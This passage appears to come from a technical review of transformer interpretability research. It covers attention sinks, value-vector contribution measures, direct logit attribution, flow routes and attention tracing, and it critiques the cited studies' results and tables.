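Cunningham and Muça Cirone next asked how well some of the three factors could predict contribution weights in Llama-3.1-8B without the others. They multiplied the chosen factors together, fitted a straight line to 5 million sampled points, and computed R², the share of the variance that the line explains. These are the results on FineWeb-Edu:

| Factors | All tokens | First token | Later tokens |
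|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative length | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.036 | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention weight × length | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Length × cosine | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

All three factors together would score 1 in every column, because their product is the contribution weight. The table therefore shows how much an analyst loses by leaving out a factor, but not whether contribution weights are a good measure.

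For later tokens, attention weights alone explain less than half of the variance. Adding direction raises the share to 0.834, while adding length instead raises it only to 0.579. When the first token is pooled with the rest, adding length helps more than adding direction, probably because length distinguishes sinks from other heavily attended tokens. The figures were similar on GSM8K.

For the first token, attention explains only 0.079 of the variance in its contribution, while length and direction together explain 0.725. Cunningham and Muça Cirone go too far in concluding that the first token's contribution is independent of its attention score, because the attention weight still multiplies that contribution. Attention to the first token is high in most heads, and a factor that stays within a narrow range explains little variance however large its effect.

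Direction also concentrates the contributions on fewer tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token, the attention weights have an average entropy of 2.61, equivalent to an even spread over about 14 tokens. The absolute contribution weights have an average entropy of 2.27, equivalent to about 10 tokens.

### How much the first token contributes

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also averaged each measure for the first token over layers, heads and target positions:

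| Measure | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Norm-based measure | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Contribution weight | 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The paper describes a steady trend in which accounting for length reduces the first token's measured importance and accounting for direction reduces it further. The table supports this poorly. In the 1B model, the contribution weight, which includes direction, is higher than the norm-based score. The 3B and 8B columns are identical to three decimals, which looks like a copying error, since the two models have different entropies elsewhere in the appendix. The gap between the attention and contribution figures is still wide enough to support the main point, that attention exaggerates the first token's share. The claimed fivefold reduction in the 8B model depends on the 8B column, which may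 be wrong.

Even a share of 0.142 is large compared with an even split, which would give each token in a text of several hundred tokens well under 1 per cent. Mudarisov and colleagues found something similar when they identified the source token with the largest product of attention weight and value length at each position. The first token was most often that source in about 60 per cent of the heads of Llama-3.2-1B and 51 per cent of those of Gemma-7B. In the other three models they studied, the largest group of heads had no such favoured source. A short value vector can still make the longest contribution in a head if its attention weight is very large.

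### Heads that switch off

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, explain sinks as a way for a head to switch off. They trained a transformer with one layer and one head on artificial sequences of characters. After most characters, the probabilities of the next one depend only on the current character. But three characters are triggers, and each is followed by a copy of the character just before it, so the model needs attention to predict the copy.

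The trained head attended to the preceding character at a trigger and mostly to the start token everywhere else. The start token's projected value vector was the shortest in the sequence. When Guo and colleagues removed the attention layer's output, the model could no longer copy, but its other predictions were just as good. They call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere. They also found a head in Llama-2-7B that is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia text.

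Their theory describes how training could produce this pattern. If the start token's value vector is small, a head with nothing useful to add can reduce its output by attending to that token, so training raises the attention score. Once most positions attend to the start token, any content in its value vector would disturb all their predictions, so training shrinks the vector. Each change reinforces the other. This feedback depends on the softmax. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with a function that doesn't make the weights sum to one, the model solved the same task without forming a sink.

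The theory also contains a detail that bears on the later dispute. Let a be the attention weight on the start token and w the average value vector of the other tokens under the remaining weight. At the optimum, in a simplified version of the model, the start token's value vector is

s = c·**1** − ((1 − a) / a) w

where c·**1** is a vector with the same number in every entry. The head's output is then

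a s + (1 − a) w = a c·**1**

which adds the same amount to every character's score and so leaves the predictions unchanged. The sink keeps the head silent by cancelling the other tokens' contributions. If a is 0.9 and c is zero, its vector is one ninth as long as w and points the opposite way. Guo and colleagues emphasise the short length, but their equations already include an opposing direction. The simplified model assumes that w is the same at every position. In real text it varies, so a sink with a fixed value vector could cancel only the part that different contexts have in common.

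### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Another account is that sinks limit mixing across the whole network. Every attention layer mixes information between positions, and after dozens of layers the hidden states could become too similar to be useful. Attention to a short value vector causes almost no mixing, so a sink would let each position keep more of its own information. In Gemma 7B, a change to the second token's input spreads less to the other positions when a start token is there to act as a sink.

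*One Token Is Enough* applies this idea to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps. These models have no fixed start token, and their sinks move from step to step. The sinks still have short value vectors, with an average length of 2.36 in LLaDA, compared with 7.60 for ordinary tokens. In Dream, the averages were 3.15 and 7.79. Adding one permanent sink token that attends only to itself improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six of eight benchmarks and a smaller model on seven.

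The brake account is compatible with the dormant-head account, since a network with many dormant heads mixes less information between tokens. Neither account requires the sink's value vector to point in a particular direction.

### The claim of active suppression

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the direction does matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's projected value vector has an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, while the later tokens' vectors have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. They conclude that a sink actively suppresses information. Contributions from many small attention weights add up along the direction that the later tokens share, and the sink subtracts part of this drift.

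Mudarisov and colleagues independently found the same opposition in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, with median cosines between −0.1 and −0.2, and they too interpret it as a learned subtraction. They measured value vectors before the output matrix, where the angles partly depend on how the weights are written down, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone's projected vectors do not have this problem. The opposition therefore seems well established, though what it does for the model is less certain.

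### Why the shortest output comes before full attention

If a sink worked only by being short, one might expect a head's output to keep shrinking as the sink took more of the attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama-3.1-8B the output is shortest when the sink has clearly less than all of it. To see why, write α for the sink's attention weight, ṽ_1 for its projected value vector, and w for the average of the other tokens' vectors under the remaining weight. The output is α ṽ_1 + (1 − α) w, so

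‖o‖² = α²‖ṽ_1‖² + 2α(1 − α)⟨ṽ_1, w⟩ + (1 − α)²‖w‖²

If ‖w‖ and ⟨ṽ_1, w⟩ stay roughly constant, this is a parabola in α that opens upwards. Straight-line fits supported that assumption, with a median R² above 0.7 in most layers. In the toy head, where source 1 is the sink, the output's length falls from 0.40 to 0.11 as the sink's weight rises from 0.7 to 0.9. It then rises to 0.20 at a weight of 1, where only the sink's own vector remains.

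Cunningham and Muça Cirone attribute the early minimum to the sink's opposing direction, but their own formula shows that opposition is not necessary. The minimum comes before α = 1 unless

‖ṽ_1‖ / ‖w‖ ≤ cos(ṽ_1, w)

If a sink's vector is nonzero and at right angles to the other tokens' vectors, its cosine with them is zero, so it also produces an early minimum.

A rough calculation shows how much the opposition adds. Suppose ordinary value vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another. The average of many such vectors has a length of about 0.45. Suppose also that the sink's vector has length 0.2, within the range that Mudarisov and colleagues measured, and a cosine of −0.2 with each of the others. The head's output then has these lengths, alongside those for two other kinds of sink:

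| Attention to sink | Sink of zero length | Sink at right angles | Opposing sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With these numbers, the opposing sink shortens the output more than a zero vector would only while its attention weight is below two thirds. Above that, the sink's own vector makes up so much of the output that a zero vector would shorten it more. The first token's average weight in the Llama models is around two thirds. An opposing sink may therefore suppress the output in partly active heads, while in dormant heads it mainly adds a small vector of its own.

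### Shrinking the sink's value vector

To test whether sinks are passive, Cunningham and Muça Cirone multiplied the first token's value vector by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, leaving its attention weights unchanged. They used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens each from FineWeb-Edu. Perplexity rose as the factor got smaller. Shrinking the value vector would not have this effect if the token only absorbed spare attention, so the experiment is good evidence that the model uses the sink's value vector.

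Shrinking the sink token's value vector gives weaker evidence for suppression, because it removes everything the vector supplies. The model might instead use the vector as a constant that its heads add when they have nothing else to add. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes the first token as acting like a bias. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) suggests this is because sink tokens have extremely large entries in a few dimensions of their hidden states, and normalisation turns these states into nearly the same vector. Their value vectors would then be nearly constant too. Replacing the sink's value vector with one of the same length at right angles to the other tokens' value vectors would help distinguish the two explanations, since it would remove the sink's opposition to those vectors but keep a constant.

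Cunningham and Muça Cirone's other evidence comes from heads with short outputs. They drew a cone around the average direction of the non-sink value vectors, wide enough to contain 90 per cent of them. The short outputs mostly lay outside the cone when the sink was present, but moved inside when they set the sink's value vector to zero. This result follows almost entirely from the geometry, because without the sink a head's output is a positively weighted sum of the other tokens' value vectors, and such a sum of vectors within a cone stays within it. The result confirms that the sink changes the output's direction, but it doesn't show that the output would contain harmful noise without the sink.

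### Different sinks may do different things

Part of the disagreement may come from treating all sinks alike. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink with the same attention pattern in vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. In early and middle layers, sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, which fits a head that is switched off. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every position, so they broadcast information.

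Setting a short sink's value to zero made little difference, but giving it an ordinary token's value was disruptive. The vision models were, however, sensitive to removing a broadcasting sink's contribution. Language models may differ, since each patch in a vision model can attend to every other patch. But if language models' sinks are also a mix of the two kinds, shrinking the sink in 29 layers at once would measure the combined effect of both, and a few heads could account for the rise in perplexity.

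*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction in language models, where only sinks with large value vectors strongly affect a head's output. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence that the direction of the sink's value vector is useful. Turning head outputs towards that direction, without changing their length, improved performance in models that handle text, sound and images. This counts somewhat against the idea that the sink's direction only cancels noise.

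Developers have also tried giving heads another place to put spare attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learnable sink like the one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which takes up attention weight but has no value vector. It absorbed most of the spare attention in some heads, but the first token remained a strong sink in several others. Those heads may use something in the first token's value vector that the learnable sink lacks, or training may just have settled on the first token as a sink. MiniMax left the learnable sink out of its final design.

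In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) address the separate question of why the first position becomes a sink. They point out that in GPT-like models the first token can attend only to itself, so each head passes on that token's value vector unmixed. They forced the sixteenth token of ordinary passages into the same state. The proportion of heads in which that token drew more than 30 per cent of the attention rose in all five models they tested, from 0.7 to 84 per cent in Llama-2-7B but only from 4 to 15 per cent in Mistral-7B.

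This explains where a sink forms, but not what its value vector does afterwards. Sinks that arise naturally at later tokens are also harder to explain. *Attention Sinks* (2025) objects that these sinks depend on the text, which a constant bias should not, and that a head needs only one sink to go dormant. *What are you sinking?* instead describes sinks as reference points that give the model's hidden states a stable coordinate system.

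### Deciding which tokens to keep in memory

The same measures can help decide which tokens to keep in a model's cache. During text generation, the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens there, and long texts can make the cache too large. Methods such as H2O and SnapKV keep the tokens that have received the most attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that this assumes attention tracks a token's causal importance. Cunningham and Muça Cirone cite methods that also consider the size of the value vector, which can favour a moderately attended token with a long value vector over a heavily attended one that adds little. Sinks need separate treatment. Deleting a token from the cache removes its key as well as its value, so its attention weight passes to the remaining tokens, as in attention knockout.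 A rule based on length would delete source 1 of the toy head first, although that deletion changes the output most.

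## Tracing a prediction to heads and source tokens

To find the heads and tokens behind a particular answer, a researcher has to measure each contribution along the direction that raises that answer's score. Lengths, distances and contribution weights are not enough, because they do not depend on which word the model is about to predict.

### Projecting a contribution onto the answer

A language model's final scores for the tokens in its vocabulary are called logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Each logit is the dot product of the normalised final hidden state with a learned vector for that token. With the normalisation's scale fixed, as in the whole-block measures, the logit splits into one number for each vector in the residual stream's sum, apart from constants. Let d_y be the learned vector for token y with the fixed normalisation folded in. Through a given head, source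 j then supplies

φ_j = α_ij ⟨ṽ_j, d_y⟩

to the logit of y, where i is the position that makes the prediction. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. Suppose the toy head acts at that position and the answer's direction is (0, 1):

| Source | Contribution | Length | Contribution weight | Effect on the answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.14, 0) | 0.14 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0) | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0 |
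| 3 | (0, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Only source 3 raises the logit, although source 2 has both the longest contribution and the largest contribution weight.

Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore often subtract the average logit or the logit of a rival answer. If the rival's direction is (1, 0), the direction that separates the two answers is (−1, 1), and the three sources score 0.14, −0.40 and 0.30. Source 1 now supports the answer because it lowers the rival's logit, and source 2 counts against the answer. The choice of comparison can change both the ranking and the signs.

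Direct logit attribution covers only the direct path from a head to the logits. It gives no credit to a head at an earlier position, or to a vector that points away from the answer until a later block transforms it.

### How separate contributions add up to a fact

Researchers had mostly applied direct logit attribution to whole heads. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, split each head's attribution by source token to study how models recall facts. They gave Pythia-2.8b 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations. They kept only prompts for which the correct answer's logit was among the model's ten highest. For each head, they compared how much of the correct answer's logit came from the subject ("The Colosseum") and how much from the relation ("is in the country of").

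They call a head a subject head if the subject supplies, on average, more than ten times as much as the relation, and a relation head if the reverse holds. The rest are mixed heads. Subject heads promote facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. For example, one raises "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, without favouring the right one. Feed-forward blocks at the last position do much the same.

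The next table shows how common each type was among the ten strongest heads for each prompt, and how much of the correct answer's logit it supplied. The last two columns show how much the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose when Chughtai and colleagues cut the direct path from each group to the logits. They cut only that path because other components tend to compensate when a head is removed entirely.

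| Component | Share of top ten heads | Share of logit | Rise in loss, sports | Rise in loss, countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 37% | 18% | 17% | 250% |
| Relation heads | 33% | 24% | 254% | 710% |
| Mixed heads | 30% | 27% | 346% | 375% |
| Feed-forward blocks | | 30% | 483% | 207% |

Chughtai and colleagues conclude that every group matters for every relation. The logit shares support this only roughly, because they leave out several components that work against the answer. The losses also vary widely. For questions about a food's main nutrient, cutting the relation heads' direct path raised the loss by only 11 per cent.

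For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one mixed head in layer 22 draws on both the relation tokens and the name. From the relation tokens, it adds 1.082 to the logit of "games" and 1.026 to that of "basketball", so these tokens alone would favour "games". From the name, it adds 0.397 to "basketball", more than to any other token. Over all source tokens, it adds the most to "basketball", 1.427, compared with 1.354 for "games".

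The same thing happens across heads. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "basketball" and "Chicago", and the relation heads add 2 to those of "basketball" and "tennis". Each group alone raises two words equally, but together they add 4 to "basketball" and 2 to each of the other words. After the softmax, this difference of 2 makes "basketball" about seven times as probable as either of the others. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that models tend to use such sums because several simple mechanisms are easier to build than one that selects exactly the right fact.

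Classifying these heads by attention weights would have put most of them in the same groups, since subject heads mostly attend to the subject and relation heads to the relation. But attention weights could not have shown that the relation tokens contribute part of the correct answer's logit, or that some heads retrieve facts other than the one requested.

The labels "subject" and "relation" also refer to token positions, which may hold information from other tokens. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, one head reads only the relation tokens but still promotes basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player. Earlier heads had copied facts about the player into the relation's hidden states, so information that came from the name was attributed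 to the relation tokens. Chughtai and colleagues expect this problem to grow in longer texts.

### Heads that retrieve an answer without copying it

Attention should be a poorer guide when a head attends to one word and promotes another. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) studies such cases with a method called LOCOS, using long texts with one relevant passage, the needle, inserted among irrelevant material. In an earlier test by Wu and colleagues, a head scores when its strongest attention falls on a needle token that matches the token the model produces. This works if the model copies its answer from the needle. On NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions require the model to understand the needle, a head may have to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki". The best head's average score on the earlier test fell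 from 0.97 on literal questions to 0.03 on NoLiMa.

LOCOS instead computes φ_j for every source position when the model produces a correct answer token. It adds up the needle's scores and subtracts what a stretch of the same length supplies on average in the rest of the text:

S = Σ_{j in needle} φ_j − (n / (N − n)) Σ_{j outside} φ_j

Here n is the number of tokens in the needle and N is the number in the whole text. In an illustration by Gema and colleagues, a 12-token needle adds 4.7 to the answer's logit, and the other 2,988 tokens together add 58.3, or 0.23 for every 12 tokens. Subtracting 0.23 from 4.7 gives the head a score of about 4.5. A head that raises the answer's logit equally from every position scores zero, because it has retrieved nothing from the needle.

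They then disabled the top-ranked heads by replacing each head's query with a fixed average, so that its attention no longer depended on the question in the current text. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B's answers matched the correct ones with 50 heads disabled, measured by ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. The intact model scored 0.401.

| Ranking of heads | ROUGE-L with 50 heads disabled |
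|---|---|
| Earlier test, on literal questions | 0.292 |
| Attention weights, with LOCOS's subtraction | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left the score at 0.358 or above. About half of LOCOS's lead over the earlier test therefore comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, and the other half from including the value vectors. The value vectors also helped in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B, but made little difference in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, the ranking by attention did better when Gema and colleagues disabled 20 or 50 heads. They conclude that including the value vectors mainly improves reliability, since only LOCOS found highly influential heads in all six models.

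The method selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so disabling them might lower the logit whether or not they retrieve anything. To test for this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the lowest scores, all of them negative, and performance barely changed. They interpret a negative score as a large contribution to the answer from outside the needle. But a head that lowers the answer's logit from within the needle also gets a negative score, and disabling it shouldn't hurt performance, which makes the control less convincing.

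Better evidence comes from tasks with no text to search, such as recalling well-known facts and simple arithmetic, where performance stayed near its original level with the same heads disabled. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, disabling them cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08. But the advantage over the earlier test was less consistent on tasks like MuSiQue. Across six models and two benchmarks, disabling the LOCOS heads reduced performance the most in 6 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs.

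The ranking of individual heads is also uncertain. Gema and colleagues measured each head's causal effect by patching its activations. Only two of the ten heads with the largest effects in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in LOCOS's top ten. The LOCOS heads matter as a group, but a high score does not show that the model depends on that particular head. Part of the mismatch could come from indirect effects, which LOCOS does not count.

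### Following routes back from the prediction

To include indirect effects, an analyst has to follow contributions through earlier layers and other positions. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) treats a run of the model as a graph. Its nodes are the hidden states at every position, after each attention block and after each whole layer. Its edges are the vectors that form those states: the source contributions, the feed-forward outputs and what the residual connections carry forward.

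Each edge receives a score from ALTI's distance rule, which measures how close the edge's vector lies to the state it helps to form. Ferrando and Voita score the heads separately and then add up the scores of all heads that link the same two positions. The algorithm works backwards:

1. Start from the final hidden state at the position that makes the prediction.
2. Keep every incoming edge whose score exceeds a threshold τ.
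3. Move to the states from which those edges come, and repeat until no edges remain to follow.

The prediction determines only where this search starts. The scores do not depend on which token the model predicts, so a route can leave out the source that matters most for the answer. If the toy target already holds (2, 1), sources 2 and 3 score 0.11 and 0.08. A threshold of 0.1 keeps source 2 and drops source 3, the only one that raises the logit of an answer in direction (0, 1). Ferrando and Voita used lower thresholds, between 0.01 and 0.04, but real models divide the total among many more edges.

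Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with circuits, the sets of components that other researchers had found by copying activations between contrasting prompts. In one task, GPT-2 Small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes contained most of the heads in the known circuit, plus several that were active on almost every prompt. These extra heads largely disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head was active on similar sentences with three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models that used both methods, similarly notes that flow routes do not need matched pairs of prompts but tend to give larger circuits with more generic components.

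In a second task, the results depend on the choice of contrasting prompt. The model sees a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and has to continue with a number above 41. The original study used prompts ending in 01 as its contrast, but the flow routes for these contained the same heads, since the model still has to find a larger number. When the prompts ended in 00 instead, the task-specific heads became less important. Ferrando and Voita reasonably conclude that patching is fragile, but their own method also needs a contrasting prompt to separate task-specific heads from generic ones.

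The clearest advantage of flow routes is speed. For 50 examples of the task with names, they took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method. This made it practical to study Llama-2-7B on 1,000 sentences of ordinary web text. In many layers, the most important heads took most of their input from the previous token, and heads that joined the fragments of a word were prominent in the lower layers. Some heads that scored among the lowest on web text were among the most important for addition, and other heads specialised in code or in languages other than English.

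The routes also showed that, in most layers, neither attention nor the feed-forward blocks added much to the hidden state of the first full stop in a text, and that this full stop functioned like the start token for later tokens. This happened even after "St" in "St. Thomas", where the full stop does not end a sentence.

*Harmonic Circuit* (Yu and Xia, 2026) applied flow routes to two models that generate music as text, ChatMusician-7B and MuPT-190M. The models had to complete a chord progression that starts on the home chord, moves away, and returns to it through the chord on the fifth note of the scale. Yu and Xia combined all heads that link two positions into one edge. Starting from the last position, they repeatedly added the strongest available edge until every token was connected, which used fewer than 6 per cent of the edges between tokens.

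They then set the attention weights on those edges to zero without raising the others, which removes exactly those edges' source contributions. On 963 passages from folk tunes, both models lost most of their ability to predict the final chord, while removing the same number of random edges had little effect. Random edges are an easy baseline to beat because most edges are weak. A comparison with edges chosen by attention weight alone would have shown whether using the value vectors improved the selection. The selected edges also differed from passage to passage, so the study did not find one fixed circuit for this progression.

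### Signs, queries and keys

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) raises two objections to flow routes. First, the scores have no sign, so they don't distinguish a vector that suppresses an answer from one that promotes it. Second, the routes follow only values and treat attention weights as fixed, so they leave out a head's effect on where later heads attend. In the Mary and John task, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice and change the queries of later heads so that the later heads copy "Mary" instead. This effect is central to the answer, but the routes miss it because it passes through queries.

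The UNPACK method starts with the signed effect of each component on the answer's logit and passes this credit backwards. At a head, it first divides the credit among the source positions. It then splits each position's share equally among the query, key and value, and divides each third among the earlier components that helped to form it. Shares can become very large when positive and negative parts nearly cancel, a problem that contribution weights also have. UNPACK limits this by never dividing by less than 80 per cent of the sum of the parts' absolute values. Parts of 0.5 and −0.4 therefore get shares of about 0.69 and −0.56 instead of 5 and −4, but the shares no longer add up to one.

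Flow-route scores ignore the predicted token, so in control sentences with no repeated name, they gave a name's position 7.2 per cent of the credit both for predicting that name and for predicting an unrelated one. UNPACK gave it 23.9 per cent for predicting that name and 8.7 per cent for the unrelated one. In sentences like the one above, UNPACK gave the second "John" only 7.3 per cent of the credit for predicting "John", which fits a mechanism that suppresses the repeated name.

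The extra steps made almost no difference when the methods ranked input tokens in ordinary text. Chen and colleagues blanked out the tokens of 300 sentences in GPT-2 Small, either from most to least important or in the opposite order, and measured the gap between the two probability curves. The average gap was 0.085 for UNPACK and 0.084 for flow routes, compared with about zero for a random ranking. Signs and queries therefore seem to matter more for explaining a mechanism than for finding the words that influenced a prediction. The equal three-way split is also a convention, because the model's computation doesn't determine how much credit each part should get.

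### Why a head attends where it does

UNPACK distributes credit through queries and keys, but it doesn't identify which property of a token the head responds to. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give an example where this is the main question. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their earlier method, which holds the attention weights fixed, correctly traced the answer to the word "Sally" in the prompt, but it didn't explain why the model attended to that word and not another.

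Their solution is to split the attention score as well. Before the softmax, a head's score for target i and source j is x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ, apart from a constant factor. If each hidden state is a sum of features, which are directions with a recognisable meaning, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

x_i = Σ_a f_a and x_j = Σ_b g_b give Σ_a Σ_b f_a W_Q W_Kᵀ g_bᵀ

Kamath and colleagues obtained the features by training sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The unexplained part of each state enters the sum as an error term. For the second "Aunt", the largest terms suggested that the heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally" in selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally"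 and predicted common names for aunts.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that separates what attention weights explain from what value vectors explain. At the word "gleam" in a poem, one head attends to the line break after "dream". The query and key match because the two words have similar vowel sounds, but the head then copies the line break. Its source contribution is the same as that of a head that copies line breaks after exact repetitions, so one could not tell from the contribution alone that the head responds to rhyme.

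Luger and colleagues also found that a head's role in a narrow task can poorly describe what it does elsewhere. One head had seemed to select the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. It appeared to help the model repeat relevant content of many kinds. This is a reason to be cautious about labels based on a single type of prompt, including "subject head" and "relation head".

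The attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other source positions, so splitting one score doesn't fully explain it. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find the features that kept a head from attending elsewhere. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, ACC++, that accounts for this competition between source positions. ACC++ splits the hidden state into the outputs of earlier components and splits each output along the directions to which the head's query and key matrices respond. It estimates how much each piece affects the attention weight after the softmax, then removes pieces in order of importance, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. A piece that raises every source's score equally has no effect on the weights,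 so the method does not select it.

ACC++ traces a prediction using only one ordinary run of the model. It starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit and explains their attention, then repeats the process for the components it finds. On the Mary and John task, the resulting circuits averaged 154 edges in GPT-2 Small and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, down from 639 and 7,086 with an earlier version of the method.

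The smaller circuits are not always easy to interpret. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each piece from examples that activated it strongly, and tested whether a judge model could use the description to tell such examples from random ones. Descriptions passed for 63 per cent of the pieces in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. A description passed if the judge did reliably better than chance, so these figures may overstate how much of a head's attention a person could understand.

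## Recognising relations from head contributions and from full states

Direct logit attribution needs a direction that represents the answer. A model has one for every token in its vocabulary but none for a relation such as "child" or "crosses", so a researcher who wants to know which relation a model is working with has to learn the direction from examples. Popovič and Färber did this with linear probes, comparing those trained on head contributions, on the part of those contributions that comes from a single source token, and on full states.

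### Probing just before the second entity

One of Popovič and Färber's sentences describes a woman as the wife of Jackie Shroff and the mother of Tiger Shroff. The relation between the two men is "child", and the probe has to recognise it at the position just before Tiger Shroff's name. GPT-like models can't use later tokens, so any clue after that name would be unavailable. Popovič and Färber therefore used a fill-in-the-blanks prompt. The user's message contains the whole sentence with both names blanked out, and a reply supplied by the researchers repeats the sentence up to the second name. The model then has all the context except the name itself.

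At this target position, they extracted three kinds of vector from every layer:

- the head contribution of each head
- the source contribution of each head from the last token of the first entity, here "Shroff"
- the sum of those source contributions over the heads

They also carried each of these into the feed-forward block. In Llama and Qwen models, a unit of this block multiplies two numbers. One of them, the gate, has first gone through a non-linear function. They fixed the normalisation's scale and the gates at their values from the ordinary run, and read the result before the block's last matrix.

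The sentences came from FewRel, whose validation set has 16 relations with 700 examples each. In the main test, called 5-way 5-shot, a probe learned from 25 sentences, five for each of five sampled relations, and then classified new ones. Each sentence yields up to millions of numbers, so the most promising coordinates were selected before training, using a method adapted from *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025).

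The selection method scores coordinates by average precision. For each coordinate and relation, it sorts the 25 sentences by the coordinate's value. At each of the relation's five sentences, it calculates the share of sentences up to and including that one that belong to the relation, then averages the five shares. A coordinate that puts all five at the top scores 1. The probe received the 3,000 highest-scoring coordinates for each relation.

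### Accuracy with five relations

Guessing would give 20 per cent. The table shows the accuracy for two of the four models:

| Vectors the probe reads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention state | 86.79% | 75.06% |
| Head contributions | 91.09% | 89.66% |
| First entity, separate heads | 64.59% | 65.29% |
| First entity, summed over heads | 59.85% | 59.58% |
| Full feed-forward state | 85.90% | 80.37% |
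| Head contributions, carried into feed-forward block | 89.99% | 88.43% |
| First entity, separate heads, carried into feed-forward block | 71.59% | 73.98% |
| First entity, summed over heads, carried into feed-forward block | 65.85% | 68.49% |

Head contributions also give higher accuracy than the full attention state in Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, by 6.6 and 4.5 percentage points. The absolute accuracy is unremarkable, since specialised classifiers can exceed 97 per cent on FewRel.

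Carrying head contributions into the feed-forward block slightly lowered their scores but raised the first entity's scores by 6 to 9 points in these two models. A likely reason is that the fixed gates depend on the whole state at the target position, so the vector that carries the first entity's label would also contain information from the rest of the sentence.

### What the full states contain

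Popovič and Färber describe their baselines as the full states at the two places they probed. The feed-forward baseline is the gated values before the feed-forward block's last matrix. Because the block takes the whole residual stream as input, these values also reflect what earlier layers added at that position.

The text doesn't specify whether the attention baseline is the attention block's output or the residual stream after the block has added that output. A comparison with the block's output, which is the sum of the head contributions, would isolate the effect of summing. The residual stream also holds what was there before the block, so head contributions might do better just because they leave that out. Popovič and Färber call the baselines non-attributable, which fits the residual stream better, because an analyst could divide a linear probe's score among heads and tokens just as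 exactly when the probe uses the block's output as when it uses the separate contributions.

The rows for the first entity avoid this uncertainty because their summed vector is, by definition, the sum of the separate heads' vectors. Separate heads still did better, by 4.7 to 5.7 points across the four models. Keeping heads separate therefore seems to help in this set-up, though by much less than the 14.6-point gap in Qwen3-4B.

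### How a sum can hide its parts

Suppose two heads add to the same coordinate. In sentences about "crosses", the first adds 1 and the second adds −1, and in sentences about "child" the signs are reversed. Either head alone identifies the relation, but the sum is always zero. Even when the contributions don't cancel, the relation can be hard to tell from the sum, for example if the first head adds 1 or −1 depending on the relation while the second adds anything from −5 to 5 depending on the names.

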